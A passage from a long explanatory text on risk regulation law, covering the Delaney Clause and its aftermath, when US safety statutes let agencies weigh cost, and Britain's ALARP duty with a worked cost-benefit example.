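- mancozeb, on raisins and on the bran and flour of several grains
- phosmet, in cottonseed oil
- trifluralin, in peppermint and spearmint oils

In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit set that decision aside. The EPA had argued that Congress never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly. The court replied that Aramite, the chemical whose approval had provoked Delaney, was a pesticide, and that Congress had re-enacted the clause several times without objecting to the strict reading. The EPA had also cited the National Research Council's findings to show that an exception would be more sensible. The court answered that neither it nor the agency could rewrite the scheme, and that any change was "for Congress to direct". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993 (EPA, Federal Register, 1994).

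The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation told a Senate committee that a "Delaney disaster" had begun. A California Farm Bureau spokesman was calmer. He told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the state's growers did not use the four chemicals widely on crops for processing and could probably find alternatives, but were nervous about which pesticides would be next. By 1994, the EPA had listed 34 pesticides that the decision might affect, with about 100 uses in processed food.

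Few of those uses had ended by the summer of 1996. Turner reported that the EPA had completed revocations for only three pesticides, partly because manufacturers had obtained stays. The EPA also accepted evidence that modern washing kept mancozeb residue on raisins below the limit for grapes, so the raisins did not need a separate approval. Turner concluded that the EPA could have avoided most of the conflict by raising its limits for raw crops to cover the residues it considered harmless in processed food. This would have complied with the statute but allowed more residue on the raw crops.

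### What the Food Quality Protection Act changed

Congress was already trying to replace the pesticide rules before the court's decision. A 1989 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have set a one-in-a-million risk limit based only on health, but it failed after the Bush administration insisted on counting a pesticide's benefits too. *Les v. Reilly* made delay riskier for farmers and manufacturers, and a settlement approved in 1995 gave the EPA deadlines for reviewing pesticides that might violate the clause. Environmental groups also had a reason to bargain, because the National Research Council had concluded in a 1993 report that the existing rules did not adequately protect children. Bauer added that Republicans wanted an environmental achievement before the 1996 elections. In July 1996 the House passed the Food Quality Protection Act 417 to 0, and the Senate approved it the next day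 without debate.

The Act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of "food additive", so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. Raw and processed foods now face the same test. The EPA may permit a residue only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure outside work. The agency must also consider other chemicals that harm the body in the same way. The statute gives no figure for an acceptable cancer risk, but the House committee accepted a lifetime risk of one in a million in its report.

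For harms that have a safe dose, the Act adds a tenfold margin to protect infants and children, unless reliable data justify a different one. Suppose that 100 milligrams of a pesticide has no effect on animals. The customary hundredfold margin would allow people to take in one milligram, and the extra margin for children would reduce this to 0.1 milligrams. In an article on the Act, Watnick argued that the EPA had not strictly applied many of the law's protections for children.

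The EPA may let a pesticide exceed the normal limit on cancer risk if it protects consumers from a greater danger, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk may be at most twice the normal limit, so a limit of one in a million can rise only to one in 500,000, and the yearly risk may rise by at most a factor of ten. The agency may not relax limits set under the special rules for children. The normal limit depends only on health, and benefits count only through this narrow exception, although Bauer called the result a risk-benefit standard.

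The Act left all three versions of the Delaney Clause in force for food additives, colours and animal drugs. Another 1996 bill would have replaced them with a test of "negligible or insignificant" risk, but it never came to a vote in committee.

### The flavourings and Red No. 3

The FDA stopped looking for a general exception. In 2018 it withdrew approval for a group of synthetic flavourings that had caused cancer in animals, although it considered them safe in the amounts people ate. It said the clause applied "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer", even if the way an additive caused tumours in animals had little relevance to people.

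In January 2025, the agency applied the same reasoning to Red No. 3, a food dye in use since 1907. The evidence came from two feeding studies, published together in 1987, which found thyroid tumours in male rats whose diet contained up to 4 percent of the dye. In 1990 the FDA cited tumours of this kind when it ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin, but it left in place a separate approval for food and medicines taken by mouth. The clause forbids approval of a carcinogenic colour but sets no deadline for acting on old evidence, so the dye stayed legal in food for another 35 years.

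The FDA acted only after 21 organisations and three individuals, led by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, petitioned it in 2022. In its order in the Federal Register (2025), the agency concluded that the tumours had little relevance to people. The dye appears to raise the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to that change than people are. Studies found no cancer from the dye in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. The heaviest consumers take in an estimated 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times as much, had no relevant thyroid effects in male rats. The FDA found that the dye met the general test of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the clause still required a ban.

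This was a stricter reading than the FDA had used in 1973, when it allowed selenium in animal feed because the tumours appeared only after liver damage. In 2023 comments on the petition, defenders of Red No. 3 similarly argued that the dye does not damage DNA and causes tumours only indirectly. In its 2025 order, the agency agreed that the dye does not damage DNA, though it said nobody had established exactly how the tumours form. It answered that the clause does not distinguish between kinds of carcinogen.

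Manufacturers must stop using the dye in food by 15 January 2027 and in swallowed medicines by 18 January 2028. Products they make before those dates remain legal. Other colours may follow, since at least one more petition under the clause was pending when the FDA announced its decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

### Reviewing additives already on the market

The long delay over Red No. 3 shows why the way the FDA rechecks old approvals matters. In May 2026, the agency completed plans for a programme to recheck them regularly. It describes four steps: spotting and sorting possible problems, ranking the chemicals, assessing the evidence, and deciding how to manage the risk. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) reported in *FDA Releases Final Documents for Food Chemical Safety Post-Market Assessment Program* that a chemical scores highest if it may cause severe harm such as cancer,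 people are eating more of it, vulnerable groups such as infants may eat it, and new data could change earlier conclusions. The agency also began reassessing BHT, a preservative, and azodicarbonamide, which bakers use to condition dough.

A chemical can bypass the ranking if there is evidence that it may cause cancer. Covington's *FDA Takes Key Steps to Advance Post-Market Safety Assessments of Food Chemicals* (2026) gave such evidence as an example of a problem that the FDA would assess immediately, outside the programme. But in *FDA's new post-market food chemical safety program a step forward*, the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the agency would still treat previously approved carcinogenic additives as safe unless new evidence proved otherwise. The group believes the law requires the FDA to revoke an approval once an authoritative body, such as the International Agency for Research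 on Cancer, identifies the additive as a carcinogen.

That goes further than the text clearly requires. The colour clause leaves the finding to the secretary of health and human services, who acts through the FDA. The food clause says only that an additive "is found" to induce cancer, without naming who must find it. The Environmental Defense Fund's argument about timing is stronger, because a ban that depends on the FDA's own finding has no effect until the agency makes that finding and acts on it.

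### The arguments for repeal and for keeping the clause

Supporters of repeal can point to Red No. 3. The FDA considers the ban unlikely to prevent any cancer, yet companies must reformulate their products and might choose a more harmful substitute. Without the clause, the general safety rule would still keep dangerous carcinogens out of food. The FDA used its ordinary safety powers, not the clause, to remove the sweetener cyclamate in 1969. Repeal would also let officials concentrate on large risks. The National Research Council complained that the clause had led the EPA to spend considerable effort deciding whether pesticides were carcinogens at all, when it needed to know which were most dangerous.

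Turner defended the clause as a sensible division of labour in which scientists decide whether an additive causes cancer in animals and Congress decides whether the public should accept the risk. An exception for trivial risks would require officials to estimate risks near one in a million, which they cannot measure directly, and to account for the many other chemicals in a person's diet. This is a serious objection to a numerical exception, but it does not justify banning Red No. 3, where the main question was whether the rat tumours had any relevance to people. Congress could exempt additives that cause tumours in animals in a way that does not occur in humans, without accepting any known cancer risk. The FDA would then have to judge whether the animal tumours were relevant to people, which would restore some of the discretion Delaney wanted to remove.

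Campaigners also value a rule they can enforce. In both *Les v. Reilly* and the Red No. 3 petition, they only had to show that a chemical caused cancer in animals, not how many people it might harm. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council called the clause a "big hammer" and thought the 1996 Act had supplied a new one. Food and Water, a Vermont group that opposed the Act, replied that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'" The threat of bans helped win stricter limits for children, but it works equally well against a chemical that poses almost no danger.

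The clause is easiest to defend for colours, which people can do without, and hardest to defend for products that farmers or patients need. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, said in 1973 that the clause was a rational guide until it required a ban on a carcinogen with great benefits. Congress faced that problem with saccharin in 1977 and with pesticides in 1996. Both times it exempted the products and kept the clause for other additives, but it has not exempted the colour Red No. 3.

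## When may other US safety laws take cost into account?

The Delaney Clause left judges little room for interpretation because a single finding triggered a fixed consequence. Most US safety laws use looser terms, such as "safe", "feasible" or "adequate margin". Courts have had to decide whether each term lets an agency consider cost and, if so, at what stage.

### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains two phrases that are hard to reconcile. For toxic substances, the labor secretary must set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee's health suffers material harm. Congress added "to the extent feasible" after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original bill could close every business in the country. But the Act also defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment.

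In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. OSHA had evidence of cancer at much higher exposures but little evidence about the risk at ten parts per million. It relied on its general policy of assuming that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and setting the lowest limit that industry could achieve. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the limit down. According to the US Supreme Court's later account, it held that the Act did not allow OSHA to pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs".

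The Supreme Court also ruled against OSHA in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, but on a different ground. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, held that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk" that the new limit would reduce. He reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant, but thought a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

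In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, five justices voted against OSHA, but no opinion had a majority. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, Justice Lewis Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had given the secretary too little guidance. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of ignoring the Act's plain meaning. He had a point, because the words "significant risk" do not appear in the section on toxic substances. But without such a requirement, OSHA's policy would have meant setting the lowest achievable limit for every carcinogen, however small the danger.

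OSHA then had to estimate risks in numbers. It calculated that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at ten parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with ten at one part per million, and in 1987 it reissued the same limit. The Benzene case had delayed the limit by nine years. For cottonseed oil mills, the secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify a lower dust limit, according to a US Department of Justice brief, although medical experts agreed that the dust there was biologically active and recommended monitoring workers' health.

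The Benzene case left open whether OSHA must compare costs with benefits once it has shown a significant risk. The Court answered a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case. OSHA had limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung. The limit would cost the industry an estimated $656.5 million. Unions wanted a stricter limit, but OSHA rejected it because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. Manufacturers argued that OSHA should also have asked whether the benefits justified the cost.

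The government and the unions replied that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits when it wrote the Act. The Court agreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's account of the ruling (1981), noted that Congress says so clearly when it wants a cost-benefit test. Together the two cases created a feasibility standard that applies only above a minimum level of risk. A risk as small as the bread preservative's one in a million would probably be too slight to regulate. If the risk were one in 1,000, employers would have to reduce it as far as they feasibly could, even if preventing each death cost far more than the $14.2 million value of a statistical life.

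### National air limits

The Clean Air Act of 1970 tells the EPA to set national limits for common outdoor pollutants. The limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1978 the EPA applied those words to lead in four steps:

1. It chose young children as the group to protect, and 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the most an individual child could safely have.
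2. Because children vary, it aimed for an average of 15, which would keep 99.5 percent of them below 30.
3. It attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to sources other than air, such as food and paint, which left three for air.
4. It estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added two to a child's blood, so it set the limit at 1.5.

The EPA uses judgement at each step but does not consider cost. The lead industry argued that the agency should have considered cost and technological feasibility when it chose the margin of safety. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980) because Congress had mentioned cost in other parts of the Act but not in this one. In 2008 the EPA cut the lead limit to a tenth of its old level because newer studies had found harm at lower doses.

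Business groups challenged the bar on considering cost again after the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the bar in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The challengers' best argument was that an expensive limit can close factories, and poverty makes people ill, so an agency that ignores cost might do more harm than good. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that this could happen, but he reasoned that Congress would have expressly mentioned a factor so capable of cancelling out the findings on direct health effects. Permission to weigh cost had to be clear, and he did not find it in the "modest words 'adequate margin' and 'requisite'".

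The decision left the EPA with a problem, because scientists have found no clear safe level for ozone or fine particles. If the Act required complete protection, the only lawful limit would be zero. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately that the Act does not require the EPA to eliminate all risk, and that the agency may consider which risks the public ordinarily tolerates. Officials therefore set limits above zero without giving cost as a reason. *Clean Air*, an article in *Resources*, asked whether the ruling was a "nonevent", since it upheld a decades-old reading of the Act.

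Regulators may consider cost once the EPA has set the limit. States write the plans for meeting it, and they may choose the cheapest mix of controls. The EPA considers cost when it writes many of the rules that reduce pollution from vehicles and factories. Deadlines are also later where the limit is harder to meet. Under amendments passed in 1990, areas slightly above the ozone limit had three years to comply and Los Angeles had 20.

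Politicians can also influence when a limit changes. In September 2011 President Barack Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit it was about to issue, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. The agency did not tighten the limit until 2015. In 2024 it cut the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to nine. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike that limit down.

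The EPA still prepares a cost-benefit analysis of each new limit, because presidents have required one by executive order. It estimated that the 2024 particle limit would have yearly costs of about $590 million and net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. Officials could not lawfully rely on either figure when choosing the limit. A limit set without considering cost can therefore still pass a cost-benefit test.

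In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier figures had given a false impression of precision. It still stated companies' costs in dollars. Where the law lets the agency weigh costs, this makes strict rules look worse, because reducing these two pollutants has usually accounted for most of the measured benefit. The change does not affect the legal test for national air limits, which excludes dollar figures for both costs and benefits.

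### Toxic air pollutants

Another section of the 1970 Act required the EPA to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health" from more dangerous pollutants. Many of these were carcinogens with no known safe dose. The EPA feared that a literal reading would shut down whole industries, and it regulated very few of the pollutants.

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. The EPA based its 1976 emission limit on the best available control technology. It proposed a stricter limit the next year but withdrew the proposal in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the agency could not consider cost or technology, and that uncertainty about a safe dose required a ban on emissions.

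In the Vinyl Chloride case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA did not have to ban emissions but could not base its limits on technology without first deciding what was safe. Following the Benzene plurality, Judge Robert Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. He required the EPA to choose an acceptable level of risk from health evidence alone, after which it could consider cost in setting an ample margin of safety. In *Lead Industries*, the court had barred the EPA from considering cost even in setting the margin, but Bork held that that ruling depended on health criteria Congress had specified for the national limits and not for toxic pollutants.

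In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, the EPA set numerical risk levels for the two steps. First, it would presume that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. Second, it would try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, taking cost into account. Suppose a factory's nearest neighbour faces a risk of four in 10,000. The factory must ordinarily cut its emissions by three-quarters, whatever the expense. Whether it must cut them further depends on the cost and on how many people live nearby.

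Congress changed the approach a year later, and regulators no longer had to decide what was safe before requiring any cut in emissions. Congress listed 189 toxic pollutants and told the EPA to base its standards first on what companies had already achieved. Existing plants must generally match the average of the cleanest 12 percent in their industry, and new plants must match the best. The EPA may not relax these minimums because of cost, but it considers cost when deciding whether to demand more. Eight years after setting a standard, the EPA must review the remaining risk, and Congress preserved the 1989 method for this review.

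The section also lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and an exemption is in the interest of national security. President Donald Trump used this power in April 2025 to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet updated limits on mercury and other toxic emissions.

### The Endangered Species Act and its exemption committee

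The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not "jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists found that it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam and kept funding it after learning about the fish.

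In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam under the Endangered Species Act. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost". The Act listed a few narrow hardship exemptions, but none applied, and the Court refused to add another. It also refused to treat Congress's continued funding of the dam as an implied repeal of the Act. Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, thought the result was absurd and that the Court should have avoided it.

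Later that year, Congress created a committee that can allow a project to proceed even if it may wipe out a species. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains the procedure. Government biologists first assess the project. If they conclude that it would violate the Act, the agency in charge, a state governor or a permit applicant may ask for an exemption. The interior or commerce secretary checks that the agency considered alternatives in good faith and did not commit itself to the project too early, then holds a hearing and writes a report. The committee consists of six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state. At least five members must agree, voting in person, that:

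- no reasonable and prudent alternative exists
- the project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species
- the project matters regionally or nationally
- nobody made an irreversible commitment of resources too early

The committee must also require measures to limit the harm. These conditions are demanding, and agencies seldom need an exemption because biologists usually find a way for a project to continue. The committee refused to exempt Tennessee's Tellico Dam and approved an exemption for a dam in Wyoming, according to The Lens, in *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. Members had concluded that finishing the Tellico Dam was not worth even the remaining cost. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979, through a provision in a spending bill. The committee granted its second exemption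 in 1992, for logging in northern spotted owl habitat, according to Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*.

A separate provision bypasses the four conditions. The committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security, which the Act does not define. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was the first to use this provision, in March 2026, for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Government biologists had found in 2025 that the drilling programme was likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, mainly because ships might hit the animals. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) gives the latest population estimate as 51.

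The biologists had also identified an alternative that used technology to avoid collisions, so the programme could hardly have met the first of the ordinary conditions. Hegseth was concerned that environmental groups might persuade a court to overturn the biologists' opinion and halt production. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, he acknowledged that drilling did not face a halt at the time, but wanted to remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". The committee met 18 days after his request. Members generally said they had no discretion to refuse, and all voted for the exemption.

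It covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and some of that drilling could continue for decades. The committee said it did not have to impose protective measures, although those already in the programme would continue. The Harvard programme found it unclear how anyone could enforce those measures under the Act. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still gives whales some protection. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* that this law has no comparable committee.

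Several environmental groups sued. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that the committee had skipped required procedures and that Hegseth's finding was arbitrary. In June the US Department of Justice (2026) asked a trial court to dismiss a challenge, arguing that only appeals courts may review exemptions. NRDC (2026) replied that this limit did not apply to a committee that had exceeded its authority. The same month, a Maryland court dismissed an older lawsuit over the biologists' opinion because the exemption had left the court nothing to decide. In November, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported the end of another case.

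### Which words courts treat as absolute

Stevens joined the majority that stopped the Tellico Dam in *TVA v. Hill* and, two years later, wrote the opinion that let small workplace risks continue. The outcomes differed mostly because of the statutes' wording. In *TVA v. Hill*, as in *Public Citizen v. Young*, Congress had prohibited a specific result, and officials had found that it would occur. The judges in both cases enforced the prohibition even though they could see that it might be wasteful. "Safe", "reasonably necessary" and "ample" describe a degree, so someone must decide how much is enough, and judges have interpreted such words to exclude trivial risks or allow cost to be considered.

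The word "appropriate" in a statute can even require an agency to consider cost. Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency made that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA had acted unreasonably. Scalia, who had also written *Whitman*, stressed that the agency put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants themselves at no more than $6 million a year. The EPA had also estimated tens of billions of dollars in benefits from the accompanying fall in fine particles, but the Court did not decide whether those should count.

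Laws that don't mention cost are harder to interpret. Sunstein's *Regulating Risks after ATA* (2001) observed that *Whitman* left in place lower-court decisions that let agencies consider cost unless Congress has expressly forbidden it. *Whitman* seems to apply the opposite presumption, since Scalia looked for clear permission to consider cost. The cases are compatible if courts interpret silence about cost in light of the rest of the law. The Clean Air Act's section on national air limits names health as the only criterion, while other parts of the Act mention cost. The requirement that power plants' cooling-water intakes use the "best technology available" sets a less specific goal, and the Supreme Court let the EPA compare costs with benefits under that phrase in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009).

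The Court relied there on a doctrine that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so agencies now have less power to decide whether a vague law lets them consider cost.

Congress may loosen a rule that the courts have read strictly. It created the exemption committee within five months of *TVA v. Hill*, but it has kept the health-only test for national air limits since 1970. One likely reason is that the Clean Air Act lets states and regulators consider cost in deciding how to meet a limit, whereas the original Endangered Species Act gave the builders of a nearly finished dam no such flexibility.

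## How does the duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" work?

Most British safety law uses the same phrase, requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can argue in its defence that reducing the risk further would have cost too much, but it has to prove this. In the United States, judges have to work out from each statute whether an agency may consider cost.

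The phrase's usual meaning comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay without timber supports, and it hid a slippery surface, left by a fossilised tree, that did not bind to the material around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. After a fall, the owner was liable unless it could prove that preventing the fall had not been reasonably practicable.

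In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Board, which ran the mines for the state, argued that nothing had pointed to the defect in the roadway. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence because only some roadways needed support, and the Board had not compared the danger in this one with the cost of making it safe. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before an accident happens, and the company's size and wealth do not affect it.

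Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which still governs most British workplaces. Employers owe the duty to their workers and to members of the public their work may endanger. Breaking it is a crime, and an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a civil case and came before the Act. Regulators nevertheless adopted Asquith's test for the new criminal duty, which safety specialists call ALARP.

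HSE tells its inspectors that ALARP requires an employer to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. ALARP still balances cost against risk, but it favours safety more than ordinary balancing does.

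Most employers never do the calculation. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. HSE decides what counts as good practice by consulting employers, unions, suppliers and safety professionals. An employer may use another method if it can show that it works at least as well. HSE expects more formal analysis for new technologies, complicated sites and places where one accident could kill many people.

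### Three bands of risk

HSE also decides how much risk is too much at any price. Its Tolerability of Risk framework, first published in 1988 and restated in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), divides risks into three bands. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, gives the limits as yearly risks of death:

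| Band | Member of the public | Worker | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | reduce the risk or stop, except for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | adopt every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | follow good practice, usually with little further analysis |

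US rules on carcinogens usually state lifetime risk, which is easy to confuse with annual risk. A one-in-a-million risk every year for 70 years would add up to a lifetime risk of about 70 in a million, 70 times the level the FDA treats as insignificant. A worker who spent 45 years at the upper limit would have a 4.4 percent chance of dying from the job.

The bands make the British system a hybrid, in which cost cannot justify a risk above the upper limit but the firm weighs cost against safety below it. A similar division appeared in the Vinyl Chloride case, where Judge Bork told the EPA to decide what was safe before it looked at cost. But the British limit is not completely rigid. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost, which leaves some room to consider cost at the sites it covers, those that could have a major chemical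 accident.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower level. According to Fingleton, only two of the upper levels are legal limits: a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. A plant that exceeds one of the other upper levels may keep running if its operator shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. ONR may also order the plant to shut down.

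The lower limit works something like a de minimis exception for ONR's inspectors, who stop pressing for improvements there because further scrutiny would be a poor use of their time. But the operator must still adopt any measure that is reasonably practicable.

A pipeline can meet all these limits on individual risk and still be able to kill many of its neighbours at once. Operators therefore plot an FN curve, which shows how often they expect accidents that harm at least a given number of people. UKOPA says that this group risk usually matters more than individual risk in deciding whether a pipeline is tolerable. But in its guidance on major chemical hazards, HSE says that its policy is not to enforce improvements where group risk is the only concern. It asks firms to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and looks for bigger reductions in risk when old plant is due for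 replacement.

### A worked example

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's advice, shows how a firm can put numbers on the comparison Asquith described. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its probability at one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The company wants to know how much it must be prepared to spend to eliminate the danger.

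1. It values the casualties at £1.25 million for each death, £140,000 for each serious injury and £11,000 for each slight one. The total is £32.8 million.
2. It multiplies this by the yearly probability of an explosion, which gives an expected loss of £328 a year.
3. Over 25 years, the expected loss is £8,200. An ordinary cost-benefit test would stop here and reject any measure that cost more.
4. It multiplies the £8,200 by a disproportion factor, here 10, which gives £82,000.

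So the company should expect to adopt any measure that removes the risk and costs up to about £82,000. The sum looks small compared with 20 deaths because the plant has only a one in 4,000 chance of exploding during its life.

The choice of factor affects the result of the last step more than anything else. With a factor of 2, for example, the chemical company's maximum would fall to £16,400. No court has said how to choose the factor, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines unless a company already has its own figure.

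The bread preservative shows how the factor can change what the duty requires. Cutting the dose by four-fifths instead of half costs about 2.5 times the value of preventing the extra deaths. Going on to nine-tenths costs 6.6 times the extra benefit, and removing the preservative altogether costs 49 times. A factor of 2 would therefore require only the cut by half, a factor of 3 the cut by four-fifths, and a factor of 10 the cut by nine-tenths, but none of these factors would require a ban.

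The factor also offsets the low monetary value that British guidance gives to preventing a death. UKOPA's 2026 guide uses about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation, while the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million. But an operator that uses a factor of 10 must spend up to £25 million to prevent one expected death, more than an American agency would require if it only compared costs with benefits.

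HSE limits which costs a firm may count. In the draft checklist, it accepts the cost of installation, training, maintenance and permanently lost production. If a company leaves oil in the ground during repairs and pumps it out later, it may count the interest and any extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. The firm must subtract any savings, and it may not inflate the cost by pricing a luxury version of the measure.

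HSE's discount rates also favour safety. It discounts future costs at 3.5 percent a year but safety benefits at only 1.5 percent, because it reasons that people value their safety more as they grow richer. The chemical plant example leaves out discounting, which would reduce the £82,000 to about £68,000 at 1.5 percent, or £54,000 at 3.5 percent.

The least certain number is usually the probability of the accident, because explosions are too rare for anyone to measure it. According to the draft checklist, some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose a measure costs £200,000, which is 24 times the estimated benefit, so the company appears free to refuse it. If the true probability is three times the estimate, the measure costs only eight times the benefit and the company must adopt it. HSE therefore expects a company that wants to refuse a measure to test its figures or use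 cautious ones. It also won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP argument, or as a reason to depart from good practice.

### Two challenges in court

The European Commission thought the duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". Governments could limit that responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances and exceptional events whose consequences nobody could have avoided. The Commission argued that British law limited it further, because an employer could escape liability for a foreseeable accident by showing that preventing it would have cost too much. It read the directive as making employers liable for every accident outside those two exceptions, whether or not they were at fault.

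The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, C-127/05, in June 2007. It held that the Commission had not shown that the directive required liability without fault, or that the British wording fell short of what the directive did require. The court did not endorse weighing safety against money as a good way to protect workers.

Four years later, a case about factory noise raised doubts about whether the duty was as strict as regulators believed. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire and lost some of her hearing. From 1971 to 1989 her average exposure was between 85 and 90 decibels, just within the 90-decibel limit in a 1972 government code of practice. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal treated "safe" as an absolute standard, judged with hindsight, and found the employer liable.

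The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The majority held that safety is relative and depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, much as Justice Stevens had held in the Benzene case. An average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s and then had two years to act. Two companies that understood the danger by 1983 were potentially liable from 1985, five years before everyone else. In *Factory fit*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer O'Leary complained that the ruling treats an employer that investigates its risks more harshly than one that does nothing.

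Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In his view, employers only had to show that they had done everything reasonably practicable. O'Leary read the majority as holding that the cost of a measure need only be out of proportion to the risk, not grossly so. The two dissenting judges kept the stricter test. All five judges left the burden of proof on the employer.

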